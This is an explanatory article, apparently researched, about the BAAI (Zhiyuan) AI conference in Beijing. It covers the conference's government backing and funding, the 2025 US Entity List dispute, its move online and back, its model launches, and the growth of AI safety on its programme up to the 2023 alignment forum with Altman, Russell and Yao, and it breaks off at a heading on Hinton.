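# The BAAI (Zhiyuan) Conference in Beijing since 2019: organizers, format and AI safety agenda

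## What is the BAAI Conference, and who organizes and backs it?

The BAAI Conference, known in Chinese as the Zhiyuan Conference (智源大会), is a yearly meeting on artificial intelligence in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan), a non-profit research institute, organizes it. The first edition opened on 31 October 2019 and lasted two days, and the eighth opened on 12 June 2026 in Zhongguancun, the technology district in north-west Beijing. An edition has an opening plenary, where officials give speeches and well-known scientists give keynotes, and thematic forums, each with its own speakers. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023), the event is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala" in China, after the New Year television show, because of its famous speakers. According to Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026),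 a promotional release for the latest edition, the conference has hosted 14 winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science.

Much of the programme covers how to build AI and what to use it for. Another part covers AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with making AI systems pursue what people intend. Chinese organizers and officials often use the broader heading "AI ethics and governance", which covers the principles, rules and institutions for using AI responsibly.

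The organizers billed the first edition as an AI gathering for insiders (内行的AI盛会) and hoped it would become an "academic calling card" for Beijing and for China, according to *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), from the state news site 环球网. At the opening, Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's dean, argued that AI was booming but still at an early stage, and that researchers needed somewhere to discuss it calmly and in depth.

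The first edition was both a meeting for insiders and a showcase for Beijing. Alongside the academic sessions, Beijing companies such as Baidu, JD and Cambricon exhibited their products. The city's hospital authority also held the final of its innovation contest there, with ten finalists out of 85 projects from municipal hospitals.

### BAAI and its founders

BAAI was founded on 14 November 2018 at a technology-transfer convention in Beijing, with the national science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the city's mayor, Chen Jining, present. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (Deng, 2018), a Peking University news item, describes the academy as "under direction and support" of the governments of Beijing and of Haidian, the district that contains Zhongguancun. Two other new institutes, one for brain research and one for quantum information, had the same arrangement.

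ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) gives a fuller list of the parties. ChinAI is the newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, publishes translations of Chinese writing on AI. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission (the Beijing science commission) and Haidian District set BAAI up to carry out a city plan for AI, the Beijing Zhiyuan Action Plan. They had support from China's Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry), Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii. In its description for job applicants, BAAI lists companies, universities and research institutes among its founding members but leaves out the government bodies. The omission matters a little because BAAI later relied on its non-governmental status in a dispute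 with the US government.

Beijing classes BAAI as a "new-type" research and development institution (新型研发机构), a category for which the city issued trial rules in 2018. The practical difference is that BAAI chooses its own research tasks and decides how to spend its research money, according to *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026) in 北京日报, the newspaper of the city's Party committee. In 2019, Huang described the method as targeted support for selected scientists that leaves the interests of universities and companies intact.

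Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, has been one of BAAI's leaders throughout. In 2019 Zhang Hongjiang was BAAI's chairman and presided over the opening ceremony. By 2026 Huang was chairman and Wang Zhongyuan held Huang's old post, which English-language accounts translate as dean, head or president. BAAI also has an academic advisory committee of outside scientists. It began with seven scientists, including the Turing Award winner John Hopcroft, Michael Jordan of Berkeley and Steve Furber of Manchester, and was chaired by Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. BAAI scheduled the committee's first meeting during the 2019 conference and listed its members as speakers.

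### Money for BAAI and support for the event

BAAI receives public money, but it is hard to tell how much. The clearest figures are for its scholars' programme. BAAI announced that it would support 100 scientists a year until 2021, with more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) a year each, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). ChinAI gives the plan as 300 scholars over three years at about $71,000 each, which is the same sum in yuan at a later exchange rate. By the end of October 2019, BAAI had chosen 69 scholars. If all 300 had received the money at once, the programme would have cost at least 150 million yuan a year, or a little over $21 million. This roughly indicates the scale BAAI was planning for in 2019, but excludes staff, computers and other spending.

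When BAAI turned to large AI models in 2020, city officials approved additional special funds for it to buy computing power, according to Beijing Daily (北京日报), which did not give the amount. Huang said the decision was valuable in retrospect because it let China join the large-model boom in time.

BAAI's overall budget does not appear to be public. The conference's finances are not public either, so it is unknown who pays for the halls, speakers' travel and broadcasts, or whether the event covers its costs.

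There are other signs of direct support for the event. BAAI held the 2022 edition as part of that year's Zhongguancun Forum, a larger technology event in Beijing, according to Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022). The 2025 edition took place in the exhibition centre of Zhongguancun's national demonstration zone for innovation. The city may have provided such venues on favourable terms, or BAAI may have paid the full rate. The city certainly provides publicity, through its newspapers and foreign affairs office, and the time of its senior officials.

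### The officials at the opening

Li Meng, a vice minister at the science ministry, and Yin Yong, a vice mayor of Beijing, spoke at the 2019 conference. The audience included officials from the Beijing science commission, the city's economy and information technology bureau and two district governments. Jin Wei, another vice mayor, spoke by video in 2022. In 2023 the government speakers were vice minister Wu Zhaohui and vice mayor Yu Yingjie, according to BAAI's account as China Policy relayed it.

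Yin Yong returned as mayor in 2025, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025), and again in 2026, according to 千龙网's *2026北京智源大会开幕 殷勇出席并致辞* (2026). Zeng Jin, the secretary general of the city government, came both times. Neither account mentions anyone from the science ministry, which may mean that nobody from the ministry came, or only that city media were writing about city leaders.

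That leaves out 2020, 2021 and 2024, so any trend rests on five of the eight editions. The city's speaker rose in rank from vice mayor to mayor, partly because the same man was promoted. Beijing had a senior official at all five openings, while the ministry is on record as attending only two.

Judging by Yin's speeches, the city mainly wants the conference to attract companies and researchers. In 2019 he spent a good part of his address on Beijing's business climate. He told the AI researchers that Beijing on its own would rank about 28th in the World Bank's ranking for ease of doing business, and that the city's complaints hotline now served companies as well as residents. In 2025 he promised stronger and longer-term policies to attract talent, and more open-source models and data. In 2026 he described AI as Beijing's next trillion-yuan industry and said the city would treat safety governance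 as a basic guarantee of the industry's development.

The openings are weak evidence of state control. A mayor's speech shows that the city endorses the event and wants credit for it, but not who picks the speakers or sets the forum topics. BAAI's origins are better evidence. Two government bodies created it, at least some of its money comes from the city, and its first dean's own university described it as under the city's direction. An institute in that position probably avoids embarrassing its patrons without being told to. However, its new-type status gives it discretion over tasks and spending. It is fair to call the conference "state-backed", but calling it state-run, down to the individual session, would require evidence about how speakers and topics are chosen.

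### What does BAAI itself contribute?

Ding doubted in 2019 that BAAI added much to technical research. Huang had told the conference that BAAI had released the world's largest dataset for object detection, the task of finding and labelling things in images. Ding found that the paper behind the dataset, Objects365, came from Megvii, whose chief scientist was the supervising author. The paper's acknowledgements listed BAAI as one of three sources of support. Ding also questioned BAAI's plan for ten joint laboratories with companies, two of which, with Megvii and JD, already existed, and asked why those companies would not simply work with Tsinghua. Ding's self-described "cynical take" in ChinAI was that BAAI's contribution was largely public relations, which let bureaucrats believe they were doing something exciting in AI.

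Ding exempted BAAI's work on AI ethics and safety from his criticism. An earlier issue of the newsletter had covered that work through the Beijing AI Principles. So in the conference's first year, a sceptical outside reader rated BAAI's work on ethics and safety above its engineering.

BAAI's engineering has since become harder to dismiss. In October 2020 it gathered more than 100 researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies to build large models, and in 2021 it launched the result, WuDao 2.0. 北京日报 lists Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, among the project's technical leads and core developers. By July 2026 Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Ding had wondered in passing whether BAAI brought "maybe just more funding or some sort of coordinating power".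 That guess looks about right for WuDao, but "just" understates BAAI's contribution, because the project needed money for computing and a way to get rival institutions into one team. However, 北京日报 was reporting a success story about its own city, and people this capable might have founded strong companies without BAAI.

BAAI has also released models under its own name. At the 2023 conference it presented the Aquila language models under a licence that allows commercial use, and called them the first open-source models of their kind to also comply with local data requirements. China Policy pointed out that the training data were not open and that it was unclear which requirements BAAI meant. *2026北京智源大会开幕* (高, 2026) reports that BAAI introduced Brainμ 1.0, a model for neuroscience, at the opening of the 2026 conference, and that its research on Brainμ with a Tsinghua team had appeared in *Science*.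 BAAI also showed a diagnostic AI agent for heart scans, developed with Beijing's Anzhen Hospital. Wang Zhongyuan told 郑 (2026), in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, that the agent's accuracy matches that of the hospital's leading heart specialists.

BAAI is now clearly doing some of the research in both of these projects, which is a much larger role than being acknowledged in someone else's paper. Ding's question about who did what remains, since BAAI has a university or a hospital as a partner in each.

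### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which bars exporters from sending it controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that it listed BAAI for obtaining, and trying to obtain, items of American origin to help "China's military modernization". It added that BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

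The accusation covers the two together and doesn't specify which of them built what. The notice includes no evidence, and it lists addresses for both on the same floor of the same building in Zhongguancun. The legal standard for a listing is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts. A committee of several departments decides on listings by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

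The licence requirement for BAAI covers everything subject to US export rules, including some products that foreign companies make with American technology, and the bureau refuses applications by default. In the same notice, the bureau adopted a stricter policy of refusing all applications for six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. Because BAAI trains large models, the restrictions will affect its supply of chips first.

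BAAI protested at once, saying it was "shocked" that the United States had listed a "private non-profit scientific research institution" and that the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* quotes the statement with "non-governmental" in place of "private". Either word may accurately describe BAAI's legal form, but neither indicates that a city commission and a district government set it up.

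BAAI's stronger argument was that it works openly. It told Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, that it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets for anyone to use, and had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. Cheng reports more than 600 million downloads of its models, while Chen reports nearly 600 million. Openness does not fully answer the charge, since a military can also use an open model, and an institute can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. But the American notice contains nothing that could be used to check either side's account.

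The conference's keynotes show no sign that foreigners boycotted it over the listing, as was feared, and no foreign speaker appears to have withdrawn publicly for that reason. The listing was "set to make it harder" for countries to work together on AI's risks, according to The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025), published a month later. The rule restricts exports but does not ban speaking at a listed institute's event. Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, both Turing Award winners at Canadian universities, spoke at the 2025 plenary, some ten weeks after the listing. The 2026 keynote speakers were two American Turing Award winners, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto, a professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

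Whether laureates attend is a weak test of the listing's effect, though. A professor emeritus has little to lose by going, whereas an American AI company's lawyers might well advise its staff against it, and the programme doesn't show who declined an invitation. Speakers in 2023 included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and researchers from Meta and Anthropic. A better test would be whether companies like these still sent people after March 2025.

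## How is the conference run, and how did it go online and come back?

Some large American companies seem to have kept sending people to the conference more than a year after the Entity List decision. *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026), a closing report from the news site Huanqiu (环球网), lists Meta and Nvidia, along with Harvard and MIT, among more than 20 international institutions at the 2026 edition. The report does not name the people, so each institution may have been represented by only one researcher, perhaps by video link.

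### The 2026 edition in order

BAAI held the eighth conference on 12 and 13 June 2026 at the Zhongguancun International Innovation Center. Huang Tiejun chaired the opening ceremony, and Wang Zhongyuan presented BAAI's annual research progress report, according to BAAI's press release on Barchart (2026). Wang's report resembled a company's annual product presentation, covering BAAI's new foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses), AI agents, software and hardware work, and open-source releases.

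Of the two Turing Award keynote speakers, only Whitfield Diffie came to Beijing. Diffie spoke on AI and security and talked on stage with Li Chaozhuo, a BAAI security researcher. Andrew Barto spoke by video link, according to Yan (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, so Barto's keynote is even weaker evidence that foreigners will visit a listed institute. Barto discussed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Barto said that reinforcement learning and neural networks both began as hypotheses about how the brain learns, and that reinforcement learning would be central to AI systems that improve themselves.

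The opening also had two staged discussions. In a live podcast called "A Decade Ahead of the Curve", Huang and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, discussed subjects including the limits of internet text as training data. Wang Jian also complained at the conference about the price of tokens, the units of text that AI models process and companies charge for. Alan Turing had observed that a person with paper, a pencil and a rubber is a universal machine. 郑 reported that Wang told the audience that tokens as cheap as paper and pencil would set people free.

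The other discussion was a roundtable on foundation models. Wang Zhongyuan spoke with Zhu Jun and Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua, Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo project, and Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. One topic was recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI. According to the press release, the participants agreed that self-evolving AI might become a catalyst for further advances, though a press release may leave out any disagreement.

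Most of the programme was in the forums. Yan counts 25 forums with 200 talks and dialogues over the two days, or about eight per forum. If the opening took up the first morning, BAAI had three half-days left and must have run about eight forums at a time, so a visitor could hear only a fraction of them. For this edition BAAI introduced a function that let visitors send an AI agent, a "digital double", to follow other sessions for them. Huanqiu presents it as a first but does not report how many people used it or how well it worked.

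The forums follow trends in the field fairly closely. BAAI raised the number of forums on AI agents from one in 2025 to three, and held three more on world models and embodied intelligence, which is AI for robots and other machines that act physically. More than 15 chief executives of robotics companies took part, and Huanqiu described the companies as having valuations in the tens of billions of yuan. A forum on AI and neuroscience ran all day, and Huang gave its closing talk. At the first forum on education, the head of a well-known Beijing secondary school appeared on stage with schoolchildren.

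The conference also had an exhibition, where the reporter 郑 looked at an electrocardiogram through AI glasses and saw the abnormal parts marked. Another stand showed a three-dimensional reconstruction of a patient's heart for surgeons to study before an operation. CGTN (2026) pictured a humanoid robot playing table tennis. BAAI put up codes around the venue that visitors could scan to chat with digital doubles of its experts. The conference was also broadcast online, and BAAI reports more than 5 million viewers.

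### Who chooses the speakers?

BAAI invites its speakers, and there does not appear to be a call for papers, a review committee or published proceedings. The conference therefore differs from NeurIPS, one of the field's main research conferences, where reviewers select the papers from thousands of submissions. BAAI's speakers usually present work they have already published elsewhere. In 2023 BAAI invited people who had made notable advances over the previous year, including developers of the language models OPT, T5 and RoBERTa, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023).

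Established academics chair the forums and seem to draw speakers from their own circles. Liu Jia of Beijing Normal University chaired a 2020 forum on the neural basis of cognition. All five speakers, including Liu, worked in Beijing. In 2021 Zhang Pingwen, a mathematician and vice president of Peking University, chaired the forum on the mathematical foundations of AI. Its four speakers worked at American universities, but three had taken their first degrees in mathematics at Peking University. In 2022 Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University in Israel and Lu Zongqing of Peking University co-chaired a forum. Israelis, including Kraus, gave three of its five talks, and a colleague of Lu's gave a fourth.

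This evidence covers only three forums, and BAAI's staff could have picked the same speakers. If the chairs do choose the speakers, a state official who wanted to control the programme would have to influence BAAI's choice of chairs and topics, or vet the chairs' lists afterwards. Influencing the choice of chairs and topics seems more plausible than vetting lists for a technical forum on optimization.

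### Online in 2020, and back by stages

The first edition was held in person at Beijing's National Convention Center. More than 1,500 researchers came, and BAAI invited over 100 experts from China and six other countries, according to 环球网. Even before BAAI offered video links, it attracted well-known foreign guests, including Christopher Manning, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, and the statistician Donald Rubin.

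The pandemic forced the second edition online. It ran for four days from 21 June 2020, with 19 forums, up from nine the year before, and about 150,000 people watched the opening, according to Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020). BAAI made registration free for the first time. The added subjects included start-ups, transport, women in AI and the use of data against the epidemic.

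The list of speakers changed as well. Meituan's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference* (2020) mentions five Turing Award winners, including Judea Pearl, Alan Kay, Manuel Blum and Joseph Sifakis. Pearl, Kay and Blum were all about 80 or older and might have declined to fly to Beijing in any year, but a video talk took an hour or two.

In 2021 BAAI held the conference in Beijing from 1 to 3 June, with some people in the hall and others online. China still had strict quarantine rules for arrivals, so the four mathematicians from American universities probably spoke from home.

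BAAI went back to a fully online conference in 2022, from 31 May to 2 June. This was probably because Beijing was under restrictions to stop an Omicron outbreak, though the city's accounts do not include a reason. The programme kept growing, to 26 forums, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2022 BAAI Conference to Be Convened on May 31* (2022). Speakers included the cryptographer Adi Shamir and Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for her work on privacy.

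The 2023 conference brought people back to Zhongguancun but kept the video link. Sam Altman, who was touring more than 20 countries at the time, appeared by video to a full auditorium. Many of the researchers behind the year's notable models came in person. This division seems sensible, since a famous executive can fill a hall by video, while younger researchers and the people who want to meet or hire them gain more from being there.

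China Policy gives the dates as 9 to 11 June, but Synced reports that the conference closed on 10 June after two days. Synced's dates are more likely to be right because it covered the event in detail after it ended.

By 2025, outside organizations were holding their own events alongside the conference. PyTorch Day China (2025), a meeting for users of the open-source software PyTorch, took place in person on 7 June, the day after the conference opened. It directed unregistered visitors to the BAAI Conference's page to sign up. BAAI's chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, gave a keynote there about running large models on any AI chip.

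Online delivery therefore made it easier to watch the conference and to speak at it. It did less to help the city attract talent, because scientists who spoke remotely didn't see Beijing or the companies in the exhibition. That may be why BAAI returned to a physical venue as soon as it could, while keeping the broadcast.

The table lists the eight editions. A blank cell means that the accounts cited beside it do not give the figure. There are no reliable figures for the 2024 edition.

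| Year | Dates | Days | Venue | Format | Forums | Speakers | Audience | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 October–1 November | 2 | National Convention Center | In person | 9 | More than 100 | More than 1,500 on site | 环球网 |
| 2020 | 21–24 June | 4 | None | Online | 19 | More than 100 | About 150,000 viewers of the opening | Beijing Foreign Affairs Office; Meituan |
| 2021 | 1–3 June | 3 | | In person and online | | | | Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) |
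| 2022 | 31 May–2 June | 3 | None | Online | 26 | About 200 | | Beijing Municipal Government; Beijing Foreign Affairs Office |
| 2023 | 9–10 June | 2 | Zhongguancun | In person, some talks remote | | More than 200 | | Synced; China Policy |
| 2024 | | | | | | | | |
| 2025 | From 6 June | | Exhibition centre, Zhongguancun demonstration zone | In person | | | | Beijing Foreign Affairs Office |
| 2026 | 12–13 June | 2 | Zhongguancun International Innovation Center | In person, some talks remote, broadcast | 25 | More than 200 | More than 10,000 on site; more than 5 million online viewers | Barchart; Yan |

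### Why the audience figures do not make a growth curve

The figures in the audience column count different things, so they can't be compared from year to year. Read as one series, they would show a hundredfold rise in 2020, then either a fall to 10,000 or a rise to 5 million by 2026. The 2019 figure counts people who attended in person, while the 2020 figure counts people who watched one morning's video. For 2023, China Policy's "more than 200" participants are the scholars and practitioners on the programme, since the auditorium alone must have held more people than that.

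Yan puts the number of registered participants across all eight editions since 2019 at more than 600,000, an average of about 75,000 each. BAAI reports 5 million online viewers for 2026 alone, more than eight times the total for all eight editions. Both figures can be true if most viewers never registered. BAAI does not explain how it counted viewers. Video platforms often count each time someone opens a stream, so a person who looked in on five forums could be counted five times, and someone who watched for ten seconds could also be counted as a viewer.

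On-site attendance, the only measure available for both the first and the latest edition, rose from 1,500 in 2019 to 10,000 in 2026, or nearly sevenfold. The comparison is loose because the 2019 figure refers to researchers, while the 2026 figure may include people who came to see the robots, and both come from the organizer or friendly media. Still, the conference has very probably grown several times over, since it went from nine forums to 25 and added dozens of company founders.

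BAAI's press release and Huanqiu both give the number of Turing Award winners as 14, while Yan has "a dozen", which may be a loose translation of a Chinese expression for "ten-odd" that is common in reports. The names support 14: John Hopcroft in 2019; Pearl, Kay, Blum and Sifakis in 2020; Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson in 2021; Shamir in 2022; Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Andrew Yao in 2023; Richard Sutton in 2025; and Diffie and Barto in 2026. This is a good estimate but not certain, because a few of the names come from advance announcements and the 2024 edition might add others.

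However, Huanqiu says the 14 came in person (亲临), which cannot be true of Barto or of those who spoke only in 2020.

### A launch event for BAAI's models

BAAI has used the conference to announce its own work from the start. In 2019 the head of the Beijing science commission helped Huang and Tang Jie unveil a research centre for open data. On the first day of the 2021 conference, BAAI presented WuDao 2.0, which it called the largest model in the world. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

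Hua (2021), in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, pointed out that WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison makes WuDao look better than it should, because BAAI built it as a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each input to only a few of the model's many sub-networks, while GPT-3 used all of its parameters every time. The fairer comparison is with Google's Switch Transformer, which had the same kind of design and 1.6 trillion parameters. WuDao was about 9% larger.

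At the launch, BAAI introduced Huazhibing, a "virtual student" based on WuDao 2.0, in a video featuring her music, poetry and painting, Global Times reported. Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, compared large models to power plants that turn data into intelligence for every application connected to them. People from the WuDao project later founded companies, which suggests that Zhang was right about the importance of large models, though BAAI itself did not become the main supplier.

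BAAI also used the 2022 online conference to launch MetaWorm, a detailed simulation of a roundworm, and Jiuding, an AI computing platform. In 2023 Huang announced WuDao 3.0, a family of open-source models for language and images, and FlagEval, a system for testing large models with 22 datasets and 84,433 questions. Shared tests are useful, but BAAI was now both building large models and running a system for testing them.

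In June 2025 BAAI replaced WuDao with a new series, WuJie, whose models deal with the physical world, the brain and robots. The series includes Physis-v0.1, the main launch of 2026. It is a world model, meaning that it learns to predict what will happen next in a physical scene, such as a cup falling off a table. Wang Zhongyuan told the newspaper 中国证券报 that Physis compresses video, depth measurements, three-dimensional shapes and touch signals into one internal description of the physical state, then predicts the next state rather than the next word or video frame.

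Wang distinguished this from four existing approaches, which centre on language, pixels, three-dimensional structure or visual features. Wang noted that a video generator can show a pig flying because its makers trained it on many science fiction films and did not require its output to obey physics.

BAAI describes Physis as the world's first general world foundation model. Wang was more careful in the interview, calling it "only version 0.1" and saying that the whole field is at an early stage, is short of real physical data and has no mature system of evaluation. He asked other developers to help build a common test. Until there is one, nobody can say how general Physis is, whereas in 2021 readers could at least compare the number of parameters. The claim to be "first" also depends mostly on how BAAI defines the category.

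BAAI also released four agents at the 2026 opening: the heart-scan agent, a research assistant called AREX, the personal agent behind the experts' digital doubles, and an agent that looks for ways AI could help someone obtain harmful proteins.

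## How did AI safety get onto the programme between 2019 and 2023?

When BAAI held its first conference in 2019, it had a set of principles and a new research centre, but no safety tools to launch. One of the nine forums was on "AI ethics, safety and governance" (人工智能伦理、安全与治理), which 环球网 grouped with issues facing the industry, apart from the forums on basic theory. Three of the foreign guests worked in this area, all from backgrounds in ethics and policy rather than technical research on controlling AI. They were Wendell Wallach, who directed Yale's bioethics centre; Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor at Delft and member of an EU ethics committee; and Danit Gal, a researcher at Cambridge's centre for the future of intelligence.

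The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so a session with 安全 in its title could as easily be about hackers and leaked data as about AI systems that escape human control.

### The Beijing AI Principles and a minister's warning

BAAI put advanced AI on its agenda before the first conference, in the Beijing AI Principles, which it issued with universities, institutes and companies in May 2019. The 15 principles cover the research, use and governance of AI. Most are about ordinary good conduct, such as controlling risks, obtaining users' informed consent and looking after people whose jobs AI changes. Only the last, on long-term planning, deals with advanced AI. It encourages continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and of superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

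BAAI also set up a research centre for AI ethics and safety. Its director was Zeng Yi, who also worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huang Tiejun told the conference that the centre and the principles offered a "Beijing plan" for guiding AI's healthy development.

In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng (2020) counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide by October 2020. Zeng's slides also listed schools of thought in the field, including "human-compatible AI" at Berkeley and "friendly AI" at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Both groups were concerned with controlling very capable systems. So Zeng, BAAI's ethics specialist, knew about Western alignment work well before the conference devoted a day to it.

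In his opening speech in 2019, by contrast, Li Meng, the vice minister of science, said that strong AI, roughly what others call AGI, was still rather distant and that people were using weak AI, built for particular tasks. He warned against two mistakes. One was to judge AI's future by its present state and so underrate its strategic importance. The other, which he called "deification" (神化), was to treat the future as if it were already here, believing that strong AI would arrive soon, before anyone was ready, and becoming afraid.

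Li did ask for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society, and he mentioned the national governance principles that China had recently published. But these concerns were mostly about the AI that existed in 2019. A forum on losing control of advanced AI would have fit poorly with the vice minister's speech, although there is no sign that the ministry discouraged one.

### What happened from 2020 to 2022?

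There is little information about the next three years. In 2020 BAAI held a forum on AI ethics and governance, and Meituan also lists a closing session on AI safety, privacy and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Meituan names no chair or speakers for either. Judging by their titles, both sessions probably dealt mainly with faults in existing systems, though interpretability could also help people control more capable ones.

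No title, chair or list of speakers has been found for an ethics or safety forum in 2021 or 2022. BAAI may well have held one, given how many forums it ran by then. Shamir and Dwork spoke in 2022, but cryptography and privacy research deal with attackers and personal data rather than AI that resists control.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, surveyed the field in October 2023. According to the summary reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), the release of OpenAI's model GPT-3 in 2020 led more Chinese academics to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI, but the subject was still not common enough to get a dedicated discussion at the BAAI Conference or its Shanghai counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Concordia helped run the 2023 forum, so it had some interest in presenting that year as a turning point,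 but it was also better placed than most to know what had come before.

The absence is odd because BAAI's dean, Huang, had been writing about the subject for years. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he wrote an article in 2015 on a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. He found no fundamental barrier to building one and hoped that people might merge with it, but said it remained to be seen whether they would meet angels or devils.

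In 2021 Huang and six colleagues, including Gao Wen, who sat on BAAI's academic advisory committee, published a paper on technical countermeasures against the risks of AGI. They traced the danger to three sources: people cannot interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and an AI might develop a "consciousness" beyond control. Logogram noted the similarity to Western lists of safety problems but found the paper meandering. For example, Huang and his colleagues proposed evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AI human values, then called this extremely difficult a paragraph later.

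The same year, Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman, endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, a book on alignment by Stuart Russell of Berkeley. BAAI's leaders were clearly interested in the control of advanced AI at least two years before it became a main subject of their conference.

### The forum of 10 June 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Huang and Zeng both signed it. Zeng told the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 that large generative models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were rushing to build them while few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought six months would not be enough, but would be far better than making no preparations (沈 2023).

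On 10 June BAAI held a full-day forum called "AI Safety and Alignment" (AI安全与对齐). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* describes Concordia as co-host and moderator. The advance programme in Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) partly supports Concordia's own account, as it lists Concordia's founder, Brian Tse (谢旻希), among the participants. The division of work between Concordia and BAAI is not public, so it's unclear which of them chose the speakers. Concordia had contacts from a lecture series on alignment that it had run for a Chinese audience. Its speakers included Max Tegmark of MIT, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, who were both on the 2023 conference's programme.

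The day was scheduled to open with Sam Altman at 9 a.m. and close with Geoffrey Hinton at 4:40 p.m. Longport also lists Zhang Hongjiang, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua. Topics included the safety of Chinese language models and how to make large models pursue the "correct" goals, and the organizers planned to launch the Chinese edition of Christian's book. These details come from advance listings, but Concordia AI confirms that people from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI spoke.

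#### Altman on cooperation between rivals

Altman predicted that AI might surpass human experts in nearly every field within a decade. He argued that countries would have to manage the danger together to get the benefits, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of international cooperation on nuclear power, according to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023).

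Altman proposed that countries agree on international norms and standards through a process open to all of them, and that they build trust, in a verifiable way, that others were developing powerful systems safely. (Synced reported that Altman discussed "API governance", evidently a mishearing of "AGI".) He suggested starting with scientists, who could share advances in safety techniques while respecting intellectual property. One such technique was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He also asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment research.

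Sharing safety techniques is easier than verification, because a company can publish a method without opening its laboratories, while verification needs access to a rival's work. In the reported parts of his talk, Altman did not explain how China and the United States would grant that access. He acknowledged the difficulty, saying that "great powers may have their share of differences" but had always found ways to cooperate. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences was more doubtful, telling Global Times that geopolitical tension could make an international rule hard to agree on, though cooperation might be possible in some areas. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China eight months earlier.

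#### Russell and Yao

Stuart Russell held a dialogue with Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. Russell did not think that AGI had arrived. He saw language models as one piece of a puzzle whose final shape nobody knew, and he thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not understand the world. He worried that the builders of language models could not connect what happens inside a model to the properties they want from it, whereas aircraft engineers can explain how the shape of a wing and the power of an engine keep a plane in the air. Meanwhile, companies had declared that they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risk. Russell argued that people might lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans.

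Yao worried more about the people who own the machines. According to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), he told the audience not to assume that machines are fair, because their owners may want to change other people's behaviour and can hide that intention in complicated programs. Yao thought humans had to solve their own problems before they could decide how to control AI, and should agree on a governance structure before AGI existed and an arms race began.

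Yao's point complicates alignment, because a system that does exactly what its owner intends is aligned in the narrow sense but may still harm everyone else. Russell and Yao also discussed how an AI's decisions could reflect everyone's interests, which is both a political and an engineering question.

Huang also spoke at the forum. He argued that people would find it hard to control an entity more intelligent than themselves, and that they knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

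#### Hinton on smarter machines

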